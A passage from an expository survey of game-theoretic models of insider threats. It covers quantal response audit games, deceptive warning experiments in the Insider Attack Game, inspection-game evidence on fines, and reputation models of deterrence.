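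Real systems cannot always tell an attack from normal work. If these are the only possibilities, the system's payoffs favour stopping a user only when the chance of an attack is above 13/27, or about 48%. Few employees would reach that level without strong evidence against them.

### Feeding evidence about users into the game

Tang, Zhao and Zhou (2011) also modeled players with bounded rationality, and combined their game with an algorithm for weighing such evidence. According to Joshi and colleagues, the aim was to improve on ordinary intrusion detection by considering several types of information.

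A *dynamic Bayesian network* is one standard way to combine such information. It models how something hidden, such as a user's intention, changes from one period to the next and what evidence it tends to produce. Each period, the system adjusts its estimate for these changes, then updates it with the new evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a user has a 10% chance of being malicious. Each week, 1% of honest users turn malicious and 5% of malicious users give up. Before any new evidence, the chance becomes

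0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.104.

The user then downloads an unusual number of files, which 40% of malicious users and 5% of honest users do in a given week. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the user is malicious rises to 48%. The user also logs in late at night, as 50% of malicious users and 20% of honest users do. If the two signs are independent once the user's intention is known, the chance rises to 70%.

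One way to use this estimate is to put it into the audit example as *π*, the probability that the user is malicious. The administrator's gain from auditing becomes 5*πq* − 1, where *q* is the probability that a malicious user attacks. With *λ* = 1 for both players, the results are:

| Chance that the user is malicious | Attack probability if malicious | Audit probability, QRE | Audit probability, Nash |
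|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 48% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the QRE, the administrator audits a third of the time even when the evidence does not justify it, and strong evidence raises the rate only to half. An administrator who errs this often would waste much of the network's information. The calculation also assumes that the user knows the administrator's current estimate, which is even less likely than the user knowing the overall share of malicious employees.

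Activity logs can help an analyst estimate the probabilities in the network, but they are not enough to determine *λ*. An insider who attacks 27% of the time may have *λ* = 1 and expect to lose 1 by attacking, or have *λ* = 0.5 and expect to lose 2. To tell these cases apart, the analyst would need to know the insider's payoffs.

### A sensor network with rational players

Kantzavelou et al. again assume fully rational players, so their game has no *λ*. It takes place in a *wireless sensor network*, a collection of small devices that take measurements and send them by radio to a base station. Their example is a fire-detection network in an office building. An insider who compromises a sensor could send false readings or flood neighbouring sensors with connection requests.

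The game has three players. The insider attacks or acts normally. A local detector on a sensor then reports that the activity is suspicious or trustworthy, and a global detector at the base station excludes or admits it. Neither detector knows for certain what the insider did. The payoffs are in the order insider, local detector, global detector:

| Local report and global decision | Insider attacks | Insider acts normally |
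|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, exclude | 0, 24, 24 | 12, 6, 9 |
| Suspicious, admit | 9, 18, 0 | 18, 12, 15 |
| Trustworthy, exclude | 6, 9, 12 | 15, 15, 18 |
| Trustworthy, admit | 24, 0, 6 | 21, 21, 21 |

Kantzavelou et al. report two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, but neither is an equilibrium of the full game, because they check only whether the detectors would gain by changing their actions. In the first, the insider attacks and the detectors catch the attack, but the insider could raise their payoff from 0 to 12 by acting normally. In the second, the insider acts normally and the detectors allow it, but the insider could raise their payoff from 21 to 24 by attacking.

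Kantzavelou et al. also solve the game with Gambit, which finds one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The local detector always reports that the activity is trustworthy, and the global detector excludes it with probability 0.25. The insider attacks with probability 1/3. This rate follows from the payoffs, because it is the only one at which the global detector is indifferent between excluding and admitting, though they describe it as an assumption.

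This equilibrium would be a poor result for a security team. Three quarters of attacks succeed, and the system excludes a quarter of normal activity. The local detector provides no information, because its report is the same in every case.

Kantzavelou et al. then measured how accurately two standard methods classified recorded network traffic from Bot-IoT, a dataset of normal traffic and attacks by networks of hijacked devices. The local detector used K-means, a simple method that sorts records into groups. It detected 55% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 8.4%. The global detector used naive Bayes, which estimates the probability of an attack from each record's features. It detected more than 99.99% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

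These figures describe the detectors, not how an insider would respond to them. The traffic is also very different from what insiders would generate. Only 1,909 of the 1.47 million test records, about 0.13%, were benign, whereas nearly all activity in a workplace is innocent. Most of the attacks were floods of traffic, and only 318 test records involved stealing data or recording keystrokes.

To include accuracy in the game, Kantzavelou et al. multiplied the detectors' payoffs by these rates. For example, the local detector's payoff of 24 for correctly reporting an attack that the global detector excludes became 24 × 0.55 = 13.2. In the new equilibrium, the local detector reports suspicious activity 20% of the time, whether or not there is an attack, and the global detector follows its advice. The remaining indifference condition gives an attack probability of about 0.59, up from 0.33.

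The increase comes from treating accuracy as a change in the detectors' payoffs, when it should change their information. Suppose instead that the local detector reported its findings at the measured rates and the global detector acted on those reports. An attack would then be worth 0.45 × 24 = 10.8 to the insider, and normal activity 0.084 × 12 + 0.916 × 21 ≈ 20.2, so even this fairly weak detector would deter an attack.

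The fire-detection example partly answers the objection that play never ends. The base station counts each sensor's detected offences and blacklists the sensor after the fifth. But the payoffs do not account for being blacklisted, so the prospect does not affect the insider's choice. Kantzavelou et al. also acknowledge that the preferences in their model represent only one type of attacker.

### When the defender makes the errors

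Quantal response can also describe the people who set up the defences. In *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024), a defender divides a budget *R* between two sites, and the attacker sees the division before choosing which site to attack. This attacker need not be an insider, but knows the defences as well as Joshi and colleagues expect an insider to know them.

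In the main example, spending *r* on a site reduces the chance of a successful attack to e^(−*r*). The first site is worth 1 and the second is worth *A*. Since the attacker chooses the more damaging target, the defender's expected loss is

*L*(*r*) = max { e^(−*r*), *A* e^(−(*R* − *r*)) },

where *r* is now the amount spent on the first site. The best plan usually makes the two terms equal, which gives *r* = (*R* − ln *A*)/2. With a budget of 10 and equally valuable sites, the defender should spend 5 on each.

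A defender who makes quantal errors chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−*λL*), where *L* is the plan's loss. Azim and Abdallah prove that raising *λ* never makes the best plan less likely. Raising the value of the second site can make the best plan more or less likely. It becomes less likely if all the other plans leave the first site as the weak point, because the best plan's loss rises while theirs stay the same. It becomes more likely if they all leave the second site as the weak point, because their losses rise faster than the best plan's.

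Their measure of the damage is the *Price of Quantal Anarchy*, the defender's average loss divided by the loss under the best plan. A value of 1 means that errors cost nothing. One of their simulations has five plans, which spend 10, 5.35, 5, 4.8 or 0 on the first site and the rest on the second. With equally valuable sites, the formulas give:

| Precision *λ* | Chance of choosing the best plan | Price of Quantal Anarchy |
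|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60 |
| 1 | 27% | 30 |
| 10 | 34% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 38% | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

Azim and Abdallah assumed values of *λ* instead of estimating them from decisions. In their simulations of the price, *λ* runs from 10, which they call highly behavioural, to 10,000. At *λ* = 10 the defender almost never makes the serious mistake of leaving a site undefended, but at *λ* = 1 this happens a fifth of the time and accounts for nearly all the damage. The choice of range therefore determines whether the effect of errors appears minor or severe. They also prove an upper limit on the price, but in this example the limit is about 110,000, while the actual maximum is 60.

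In their game, errors can never help the defender, because the attacker sees the plan and no plan loses less than the best one. In the audit example, however, both players choose at the same time, and if only the administrator makes mistakes, with *λ* = 1, the administrator loses 0.76 per round, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. The insider attacks less often because an error-prone administrator keeps auditing even when attacks are too rare to justify it.

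An administrator who makes errors loses 0.76 times as much as at the Nash equilibrium, so the errors are an advantage. An administrator who could commit to an audit probability just above 0.4 would deter a rational insider completely and lose only about 0.4 per round. The administrator who makes errors loses about 1.9 times that amount.

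## How people play the insider

The quantal response models described so far use invented payoffs and assumed error rates. Nobody can run a controlled trial of real workplace theft, so researchers study how insiders make choices by paying volunteers to play the role.

### The Insider Attack Game

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each player played an employee who steals company data by hacking into computers.

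On every trial, the player saw six computers. Two security analysts, controlled by an algorithm, each watched one of them. For each computer, the screen showed the probability that an analyst was watching, the reward for attacking if none was, and the penalty if one was. The player picked a computer, sometimes saw a warning that an analyst was watching it, and then either attacked or withdrew for zero points. Players did five practice trials and then four rounds of 25 trials, with six new computers in each round. They earned $1 plus a bonus of 2 cents a point, up to $4.50.

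The algorithm divides the analysts' time so that all six computers are equally attractive targets. In the first round, attacking any of them was worth about 1.4 points on average, so without warnings a rational player should attack every time.

Two analysts cannot watch all six computers, so the system uses *deceptive signalling*, which means sending warnings that are sometimes false. In the scheme tested here, which Haifeng Xu and others designed in 2015, a player always sees a warning after picking a watched computer and sees one with probability *s* after picking an unwatched computer.

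Let *R* be the reward, *L* the penalty and *m* the probability that an analyst is watching. A player who always ignores warnings loses *L* with probability *m*, when the warning is true, and gains *R* with probability (1 − *m*)*s*, when it is false. The scheme makes the expected loss *Lm* equal to the expected gain *R*(1 − *m*)*s*, which gives

*s* = *Lm* / (*R*(1 − *m*)).

Attacking after a warning is then worth exactly zero, the same as withdrawing. Here are the results for three computers from the first round:

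| Reward | Penalty | Chance that an analyst is watching | Chance of a false warning if nobody is | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 36% | 56% | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 51% | 65% | 62% |

Of every 100 attempts on the middle computer, 36 trigger a true warning, 36 trigger a false one, and 28 trigger no warning and are always safe to continue. If there were any more false warnings, ignoring warnings would be profitable.

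The theory assumes that a perfectly rational attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour and withdraws at every warning. Warnings appear on about two thirds of trials, so this attacker would attack only on the remaining third.

### How often the players attacked

Cranford and colleagues compared this scheme with a version that gave no warnings and a version that also told players how often each warning was false.

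| Condition | Players | Attack rate if perfectly rational | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings, some of them false | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| The same, with the share of false warnings shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Warnings clearly reduced attacks, but by much less than the theory predicts. A rational attacker would attack 67% of the time if every warning were true, and the players attacked even more often than that. After a warning, they attacked on nearly three quarters of trials. They did so about equally often whether the warning was true or false, as expected, because the game gave them no way to tell.

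The defender cares most about attacks on unmonitored computers. When the system used warnings, players attacked these computers about 80% of the time, compared with the predicted 50%.

### A tie that logit choice cannot break

The prediction that players will attack on a third of trials depends entirely on what people do when two actions are equally good. Logit choice gives a different answer. Attacking after a warning and withdrawing are both worth zero, so

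P(attack | warning) = exp(*λ* × 0) / (exp(*λ* × 0) + exp(*λ* × 0)) = 1/2

for any finite precision *λ*. A very precise player still attacks half the time, because neither action is better.

In practice, the algorithm makes attacking after a warning very slightly worse than withdrawing. This gives a perfectly rational player a reason to withdraw but barely affects anyone else. If the difference were 0.01 points, a player with *λ* = 10 would still attack after 47.5% of warnings. To reduce that rate to 5%, *λ* would have to be about 294.

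The high attack rate is therefore weak evidence of irrationality, because ignoring a warning barely reduced players' points on average. All the expected profit comes from trials without a warning, so a player who attacks after every warning should end up with about as many points as one who never attacks after a warning. Total points did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Players who saw warnings gained less from successful attacks but lost less from failed ones.

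Telling some players how often warnings were false also gave them no reason to attack less, because a player who used this information correctly would have found attacking and withdrawing equally good. Cranford and colleagues conclude instead that people did not consider the information or did not know how to use it.

Logit choice does not fit the results either. If players attack after half of all warnings, they can attack on at most 67% of trials, below the observed 79.4%. The attack rate without warnings implies a *λ* of about 2.9 per point. At that *λ*, players would attack after 72% of warnings only if they thought such an attack was worth about a third of a point.

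The differences between players are an even bigger problem. If each player had a 50% chance of attacking after each of about 67 warnings, most would end up within four or five attacks of the average. But almost half of the players attacked on more than 95% of trials, and others attacked on as few as 20%. Giving each player a different *λ* cannot explain this, because every *λ* predicts the same 50% attack rate after a warning. The players must have disagreed about what an attack was worth.

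### Learning from remembered attacks

*Instance-based learning* explains these differences by what each player has experienced. The theory holds that people judge an action by remembering how similar choices turned out. Cranford and colleagues built a simulated attacker on this principle, using ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thought. On each trial, the simulated attacker:

1. estimates the result of attacking each computer from memories of similar attacks, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones;
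2. picks the computer with the highest estimate;
3. sees a warning or no warning, and makes a new estimate from memories of attacks in the same situation;
4. attacks if the new estimate is above zero, and otherwise withdraws;
5. stores both what it expected and what happened.

In step 3, the simulated attacker ignores the computer's reward, penalty and monitoring probability, because the warning message covered them on the players' screens.

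Storing expectations makes a large difference. Suppose a player attacked after a warning four trials ago and won 5 points, then attacked after another warning on the last trial and lost 5. In the model, the weight of a memory falls with the square root of its age, so the win has a weight of 0.5 and the loss a weight of 1. Ignoring random noise and earlier memories, the estimate is

(0.5 × 5 − 1 × 5) / 1.5 = −1.67,

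and the player withdraws. But before the loss, the player expected to win 5, and the memory of that expectation also has a weight of 1. Including it changes the estimate to

(0.5 × 5 − 1 × 5 + 1 × 5) / 2.5 = 1,

and the player attacks again. Cranford and colleagues call this a form of confirmation bias. It also works in the other direction. A player who expects to lose withdraws, stores the gloomy expectation and never finds out whether the warning was false.

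In 1,000 simulated games with false warnings, the model's attack rate on each trial typically differed from the players' by 4 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.72. It also reproduced the spread between people who nearly always attacked and people who often obeyed the warnings. When the model used the rate of false warnings, it attacked too rarely, with a typical error of 13 points. The version that didn't use this rate matched the players who were told it to within 4 points.

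This is a better fit than logit choice, but it isn't an independent prediction. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers modified the model after collecting the players' data. Without stored expectations, the model attacked on about 49% of trials. Its memory settings are standard values, which limits how much the researchers could adjust it, but they still had to choose what it stored and what it ignored.

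The 2020 paper proposes using the model to track each attacker's experience and adjust the warnings accordingly. Someone who has just attacked despite a false warning might see fewer false warnings until they trust the warnings again. To do this, a firm would need to know about the attacks it had failed to catch, because those teach an insider to ignore warnings.

### Showing fewer warnings

Another way to make people take warnings seriously is to show fewer of them. *Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) proposed *two-way* deceptive signalling, in which the system sometimes gives no warning even though an analyst is watching, so the absence of a warning no longer guarantees safety.

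Cooney, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, tested the idea in the Insider Attack Game. Their simplest version cuts true and false warnings by a quarter, which keeps the value of attacking after a warning at zero. For the computer with a reward and penalty of 5, 100 attempts change as follows:

| | Original scheme | A quarter fewer warnings |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 36 | 27 |
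| False warnings | 36 | 27 |
| No warning, nobody watching | 28 | 37 |
| No warning, analyst watching | 0 | 9 |

Against a perfectly rational attacker, the change raises the number of successful attacks from 28 to 37. Against people who attack after 72% of warnings, the original scheme allows about 54 successful attacks. The new scheme allows fewer if that rate falls below about 63%.

Cooney and colleagues trained two machine-learning models, a decision tree and a neural network, to find the best warning frequency for each computer. They used 17,786 decisions that players had made after a warning. In the second round, players attacked after 83% of warnings on computers that showed warnings at least 77% of the time. They attacked after 71% of warnings when the frequency was between 62% and 77%, and after 61% when it was lower. One of the experiments that supplied the data had also changed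 how often warnings were false, so frequency alone may not explain these differences.

The models predicted individual decisions poorly. In the second round, the decision tree was right 72.5% of the time. Players attacked after about 72% of warnings in that round, so always guessing "attack" would have done nearly as well. But the defender needs only a reasonable estimate of how the attack rate changes with the frequency of warnings.

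The defender lost less under all three versions with fewer warnings than under the original scheme, and least under the two based on machine learning. The neural network version kept warnings frequent on safer, less tempting computers, roughly halved them on some riskier ones with large rewards, and beat the original scheme in every round. The third version, which cut warnings uniformly, produced good compliance but left too many trials without a warning, and by the last round it did worse than the original. Players attacked on more than 96% of trials without a warning, even though an analyst was now sometimes watching.

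Cooney and colleagues also tried adjusting the share of false warnings without regard to how many warnings players saw. The algorithm then showed more warnings, and the defender lost more than under the original scheme.

They describe players as gradually learning to obey the warnings. In the 2021 analysis of the original scheme, Cranford and colleagues found a slight decline in attacks across the rounds, but it was not statistically significant. If warnings train people to comply, they do so slowly under the original scheme.

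### When warnings go missing

An insider may also overlook a warning, or think there was one when there wasn't. In 2023, Cranford, Ou and colleagues, in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, introduced Confusion Signaling, which adjusts the number of false warnings to allow for these mistakes. If attackers miss a share *κ* of warnings and imagine one on a share *η* of the trials without any, the chance of a false warning becomes

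*s* = [(1 − *κ*)*Lm*/*R* − (1 − *m*)*η*] / [(1 − *m*)(1 − *κ* − *η*)],

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. Within the range, attacking after a perceived warning is again worth zero.

The researchers set *κ* to 0.3 and *η* to 0.1. Players could hardly miss a message on the screen, so the researchers imitated misperception by removing 30% of the planned warnings and adding one to 10% of the trials that had none planned. On nearly all the computers, players therefore saw the equivalent of two-way signalling with 30% fewer warnings. On the computer with a reward and penalty of 5, warnings appeared on about 50% of attempts instead of 72%, and an analyst was watching on 22% of the attempts without a warning.

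The 101 players attacked less often than those in the 2021 experiment. Far fewer attacked nearly every time, and many attacked on about 60% of trials. The defender's results differed from those of the original scheme mainly in the first two rounds and were about the same in the last two.

Players who had been caught without a warning kept attacking when no warning appeared and became more cautious after warnings. This surprised the researchers, since being caught that way might be expected to make someone more careful when there is no warning. The instructions may have contributed, because players were told that the absence of a warning always meant nobody was watching, which was no longer true.

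The original learning model predicted too many attacks. Cranford and colleagues revised it so that the simulated attacker dwells on a surprising loss and remembers it as if there had been a warning. They tried several settings and kept the best. They also made 23% of the simulated attackers ignore warnings, based on what players in an earlier study reported. The revised model fits well, with a correlation of 0.88 and a typical error of 5 percentage points. But it needed a new mechanism to explain a fairly small change in the game, so instance-based learning may be better at explaining behaviour afterwards than at forecasting it.

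Comparisons with the 2021 results also need some caution. Players in the later experiment earned 1 cent a point instead of 2, with a higher base payment, and people were not randomly assigned to the two experiments.

### Do higher fines reduce theft?

The Insider Attack Game cannot test how an administrator adjusts to insiders, because an algorithm fixes the defence in advance. An *inspection game* has people on both sides. One player can break a rule, for example by shirking at work, and the other can pay to check. The audit example is a game of this kind, so a harsher penalty should reduce only inspections under Nash equilibrium, but both inspections and violations under QRE.

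Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested these predictions with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check one person and received 10 for catching a thief. The fine was either 6 or 25 points, and inspectors received the same reward in both cases.

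Each person kept the same role for 30 periods and met new partners each period. In one experiment the fine rose from 6 to 25 halfway through, and in the other it fell from 25 to 6. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the periods.

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, when the fine rose | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, when the fine fell | 64–72% | 44–52% |
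| Inspection, Nash equilibrium | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, when the fine rose | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, when the fine fell | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The higher fine reduced theft by roughly 20 percentage points, whichever fine came first. Inspections also fell, but much less than Nash equilibrium predicts. QRE correctly predicts the direction of both changes.

Honesty or risk aversion among the potential thieves would not explain why the Nash prediction fails, because the overall theft rate in that equilibrium depends only on the inspectors' payoffs.

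The higher fine can reduce theft because inspectors make errors. Averaging the midpoints of the ranges across the two experiments gives a theft rate of about 44% under the higher fine. At that rate, an inspection lost 0.6 points on average, yet inspectors still checked 42% of the time. Under the lower fine, the theft rate was about 64% and an inspection gained 1.4 points on average, but inspectors checked only 56% of the time.

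Logit QRE predicts the size of the effect less well. With *λ* = 0.2 for everyone, theft should fall from 59% to 28%, a much steeper drop than observed. The thieves' choices imply a *λ* of about 0.34 per point under the lower fine and 0.05 under the higher one, while the inspectors' choices imply 0.16 and 0.50. These are rough calculations from averages, but no single *λ* is close to all four. The thieves seem to have become less precise when more was at stake, so an analyst who estimated *λ* under the old fine would have overestimated the effect of the new one.

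Rauhut and Junker simulated other kinds of error instead of logit choice. In one model, people misjudge how often others steal or inspect. In the other, a random element affects the whole decision. Only the second model came close to the data, when the random element had about half the weight. With no random element, simulated players who learned from experience swung widely between high and low theft, but their averages matched the Nash equilibrium.

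*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) describes an experiment with the same design and number of people, so it probably isn't a separate confirmation. It also reports that people learned slowly. Fifteen periods at each fine may therefore have been too few for inspectors to adjust fully, and a longer experiment might have found a smaller effect on theft. The field studies of sentencing that Rauhut and Junker cite do not consistently find that harsher punishment reduces crime.

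Other inspection experiments do not separate the two theories so clearly. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) found fines effective in a game where an authority can pay to check whether someone complies with a standard, but standard theory also predicted that fines would deter violations in this game. It can make this prediction when the inspector keeps the fine. If the administrator in the audit example collected 5 from every attacker it caught, the Nash attack probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, because the fines would help pay for the audits.

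### How volunteers differ from real insiders

Everyone in the Insider Attack Game played under instructions to steal, so the results cannot show how many employees would consider an attack, or whether a false warning would stop someone who had not yet decided to try. The players also had little at stake, since an average attack was worth about 3 cents and the only punishment was a smaller bonus. The Leipzig experiment came closer to real theft, although nobody risked a career or a criminal record. Participants took money that other people had earned in the quiz, and those people lost an average of 16 euros each.

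Cranford and colleagues argue that instance-based learning can handle larger rewards and penalties because it works from whatever outcomes people experience. In the 2023 paper, they acknowledge that professional attackers have expertise and motivation the volunteers lacked, and might cope better with unreliable warnings.

Practice may matter more than the stakes. The volunteers made 100 decisions and learned the result of each attack immediately. Someone considering a first theft at work has no earlier thefts to learn from, and may not find out for months whether anyone noticed. Present bias also has little effect when penalties are immediate.

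Being caught also had no lasting consequences in the game, since a player who lost 5 points could attack again on the next trial. If the first capture ended the session, as dismissal ends a job, a player caught with 50 trials left would lose the chance to earn about 70 more points, the expected total from attacks without a warning. A player who ignored a warning that was true half the time would then lose an average of 35 points. A rational player would have a clear reason to withdraw, and the experiment would no longer depend on how people break a tie.

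## How a defender's reputation deters

In the Nash equilibrium of the audit example, the administrator audits 40% of the time and loses 1 per round on average, more than half of it from unaudited attacks. Suppose the administrator could commit to auditing 41% of the time and make insiders believe it. An insider would then lose 0.1 per attack on average, so a rational insider would stop attacking. The administrator would audit only slightly more often than before, but its loss would fall to 0.41 per round because the attacks would stop.

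The *Stackelberg payoff* is the most a player can get by committing publicly to a strategy. For the administrator it is about −0.4, compared with −1 in the Nash equilibrium. Commitment helps less against an insider who makes mistakes. With *λ* = 1, the administrator's highest possible payoff was −0.77.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose the administrator announces a 41% audit rate and everyone believes it. Nobody attacks, so each audit lowers the administrator's payoff by 1 and stops nothing. The administrator would therefore rather skip each one. Insiders can work this out, so they have no reason to believe the announcement.

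Repeating the game does not solve the problem by itself. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain why with Reinhard Selten's story of a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals. Each rival decides whether to enter the market, and the chain then either accepts the competition or starts a price war that hurts both sides. After the last rival enters, there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain won't fight. The last rival knows this and enters whatever happened before, so fighting the next-to-last rival would achieve nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, so they all enter. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because it seems obvious that the chain should fight the early rivals to frighten off the rest.

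The audit example unravels in the same way if everyone knows which round is the last. Even if the game never ends, the administrator cannot average better than −1, however patient it is, provided each insider cares only about the current round. If the administrator's best equilibrium includes any chance of an audit in the first round, the administrator must be willing to accept a loss of 1 in that round to carry it out. The later rounds can go no better for it than that same equilibrium, so its average loss is at least 1. If there is no chance of an audit in the first round, the insider attacks and the administrator loses 5.

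### A small doubt about what the defender wants

The chain-store argument assumes that rivals know what the chain wants. Kreps and Wilson instead assume that rivals think there is a small probability that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to accepting competition. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight too, because giving in once would prove that it is weak and encourage later rivals to enter.

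Even a very small probability that the chain is strong can deter rivals. Let *b* be a rival's gain from entering unopposed, on a scale where a price war lowers the rival's payoff by 1. With *n* rivals left to decide, the next one stays out if the probability that the chain is strong is above *b*ⁿ. In an example from Kreps and Wilson, *b* is 1/2 and the initial probability is 1/10, and every rival before the last three stays out.

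Because the chain responds to an entry it can see, the model fits the decision to prosecute a known thief better than the decision to audit. Suppose a firm detects every theft but would rather avoid the expense of going to court. An insider who gains 4 if the firm does nothing and loses 6 if it prosecutes has a *b* of 0.4. If insiders see a 1% chance that the firm positively likes prosecuting, all but the last five stay honest, whether there are ten insiders or a thousand. (This requires that preventing a theft is worth more to the firm than a prosecution costs.)

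Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently reached much the same result. They define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. In their model, a reputation is worth more the longer the player can keep using it and the more the player values the future. A firm about to close an office should therefore expect its threats to become less effective there in the last few weeks.

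They also found that as rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, price wars become very rare, but the threat of one still has some deterrent effect. A firm that has never prosecuted anyone may therefore have a strong reputation or none, and no one can tell which from its records. As historical evidence, Milgrom and Roberts cite shipping companies that ran "fighting ships" at cut prices against newcomers, but they concede that it is hard to tell whether the companies aimed to deter others.

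### At most five surprises

The 1982 models assume particular payoffs and a particular kind of doubt. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves a much more general result. A long-run player faces a series of opponents who each play once and know the full record of past play. The opponents assign some probability, however small, to the long-run player always taking the single action it would most like to commit to. In every Nash equilibrium, the long-run player's payoff then has a lower bound that approaches the payoff from that commitment as the player becomes more patient.

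The proof depends on how often opponents can be surprised, and Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short version that carries over to audits. Suppose insiders think there is a 1% chance that the administrator always audits. An administrator of that kind was certain to audit today, so when an audit happens, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = old belief / probability that insiders had given to an audit.

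An insider attacks only when expecting an audit with probability 0.4 or less. Each time an audit follows such an expectation, the belief grows by a factor of at least 2.5. Starting from 1%, five of these surprises take it to at least 2.5%, 6.3%, 15.6%, 39.1% and 97.7%. A sixth would take it above 100%, which is impossible, so there can be at most five as long as the administrator keeps auditing (the formula for the limit is ln 0.01 / ln 0.4, or about 5.03). The surprises need not come in the first five rounds.

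In the original audit example, this reputation does not benefit the administrator. An administrator who audits every round loses 1 per round even if nobody ever attacks, which is the same loss as in the Nash equilibrium. Lowering the cost of an audit does not change the comparison, because the Nash loss also equals the cost of one audit.

The bound becomes useful if audits catch attacks late. Suppose an audited attack still does 2 units of damage. The Nash loss rises to 1.67 per round, while an administrator whom everyone expects to audit still loses only 1. At worst, all five surprises come at the start and the administrator loses 3 in each of those rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average loss is then at most

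0.99⁵ × 1 + (1 − 0.99⁵) × 3 ≈ 1.10,

which is well below 1.67.

### Random audits take longer to learn

To get a payoff close to −0.4 in the original example, the administrator needs a reputation for auditing at random, at a rate a little above 0.4. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, describe a similar advantage in an example where a reputation for the right mixture of actions guarantees a patient player a payoff of almost 2.5, compared with almost 2 for a reputation for one fixed action.

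*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extended the 1989 result to mixed strategies. A patient player can again secure roughly the Stackelberg payoff, provided that opponents observe enough over time to identify the strategy. But a random audit rate is much harder to recognise than a fixed action, because a single day with or without an audit is consistent with almost any rate.

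For illustration, suppose insiders think there is a 1% chance that the administrator audits at a steady rate *p* and a 99% chance that it is slack and audits only 30% of the time. They stop attacking once the overall rate they expect rises above 0.4. If the true rate is *p*, each round adds an average of

*p* ln(*p*/0.3) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.7)

to the log-odds that the administrator is the steady kind. The table shows roughly how long insiders take to learn, and how long the administrator takes to recover what it lost in the meantime, ignoring discounting.

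| Audit rate | Rounds until insiders stop attacking | Loss per round before that | Loss per round afterwards | Rounds until better off than under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 0.6 | 20 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 3 | 0.5 | 260 |
| 0.45 | 106 | 3.2 | 0.45 | 530 |
| 0.41 | 250 | 3.36 | 0.41 | 1,270 |

A reputation for auditing just often enough to deter insiders costs the least to maintain but the most to build. If a round is a working day, an administrator who audits at a rate of 0.41 needs about a year to convince insiders and about five years to break even. At a rate of 0.6, the administrator breaks even within five months. These figures are not forecasts, because the slack rate of 30% is an assumption and, in an equilibrium, a calculating administrator would partly imitate the steady one. A firm that needs deterrence quickly would probably do better to make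 a binding commitment, for instance by paying an outside auditor in advance to check a random share of accounts.

A long record of random audits might not convince staff if the firm knows something important that they do not. *Reputation for playing mixed actions* (Pei, 2022) studies games in which the patient player has lasting private information that affects what its opponents should do. In one example, a firm known for always making high effort can secure its commitment payoff. If the committed firm instead makes slightly lower effort on rare occasions, then in some equilibria the ordinary firm gets no more than about three quarters of that payoff, however patient it is.

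The auditors' competence could be private information of this kind. Even employees who know how many audits take place may not know whether an audit would find anything.

### What insiders can see

The calculations so far assume that everyone sees every audit. In practice, staff often can't see audits, particularly when they consist of someone reading logs, and many firms prefer to keep dismissals quiet. This makes learning much slower. If staff notice only one audit in ten, an administrator who audits half the time needs about 800 rounds to convince them instead of 53. Deliberate false warnings, like those in the Insider Attack Game, could make the record even less clear.

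Staff may also learn that a colleague has left but not what the investigators found. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses this problem in a repeated game of deterrence. In each period, a new opponent decides whether to attack. The defender receives a private signal of whether there was an attack and decides whether to fight back. Later opponents see when the defender fought but not the signals. If it fought half the time, it may have been responding to attacks or choosing at random. Random punishment does not deter opponents, because they face the same risk of it whether or not they attack.

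Luo and Wolitzky show that the outcome turns on when fighting is cheaper for the defender:

- If fighting costs less after a detected attack than when there was no sign of one, a patient defender secures at least its Stackelberg payoff. Opponents can reason that a defender who fights half the time for its own benefit will choose the occasions when it has detected something.
- If fighting costs less when there was no sign of an attack, a calculating defender tends to punish the wrong people. Unless opponents already thought it quite likely that the defender was committed to punishing only detected attacks, its record does not deter them.

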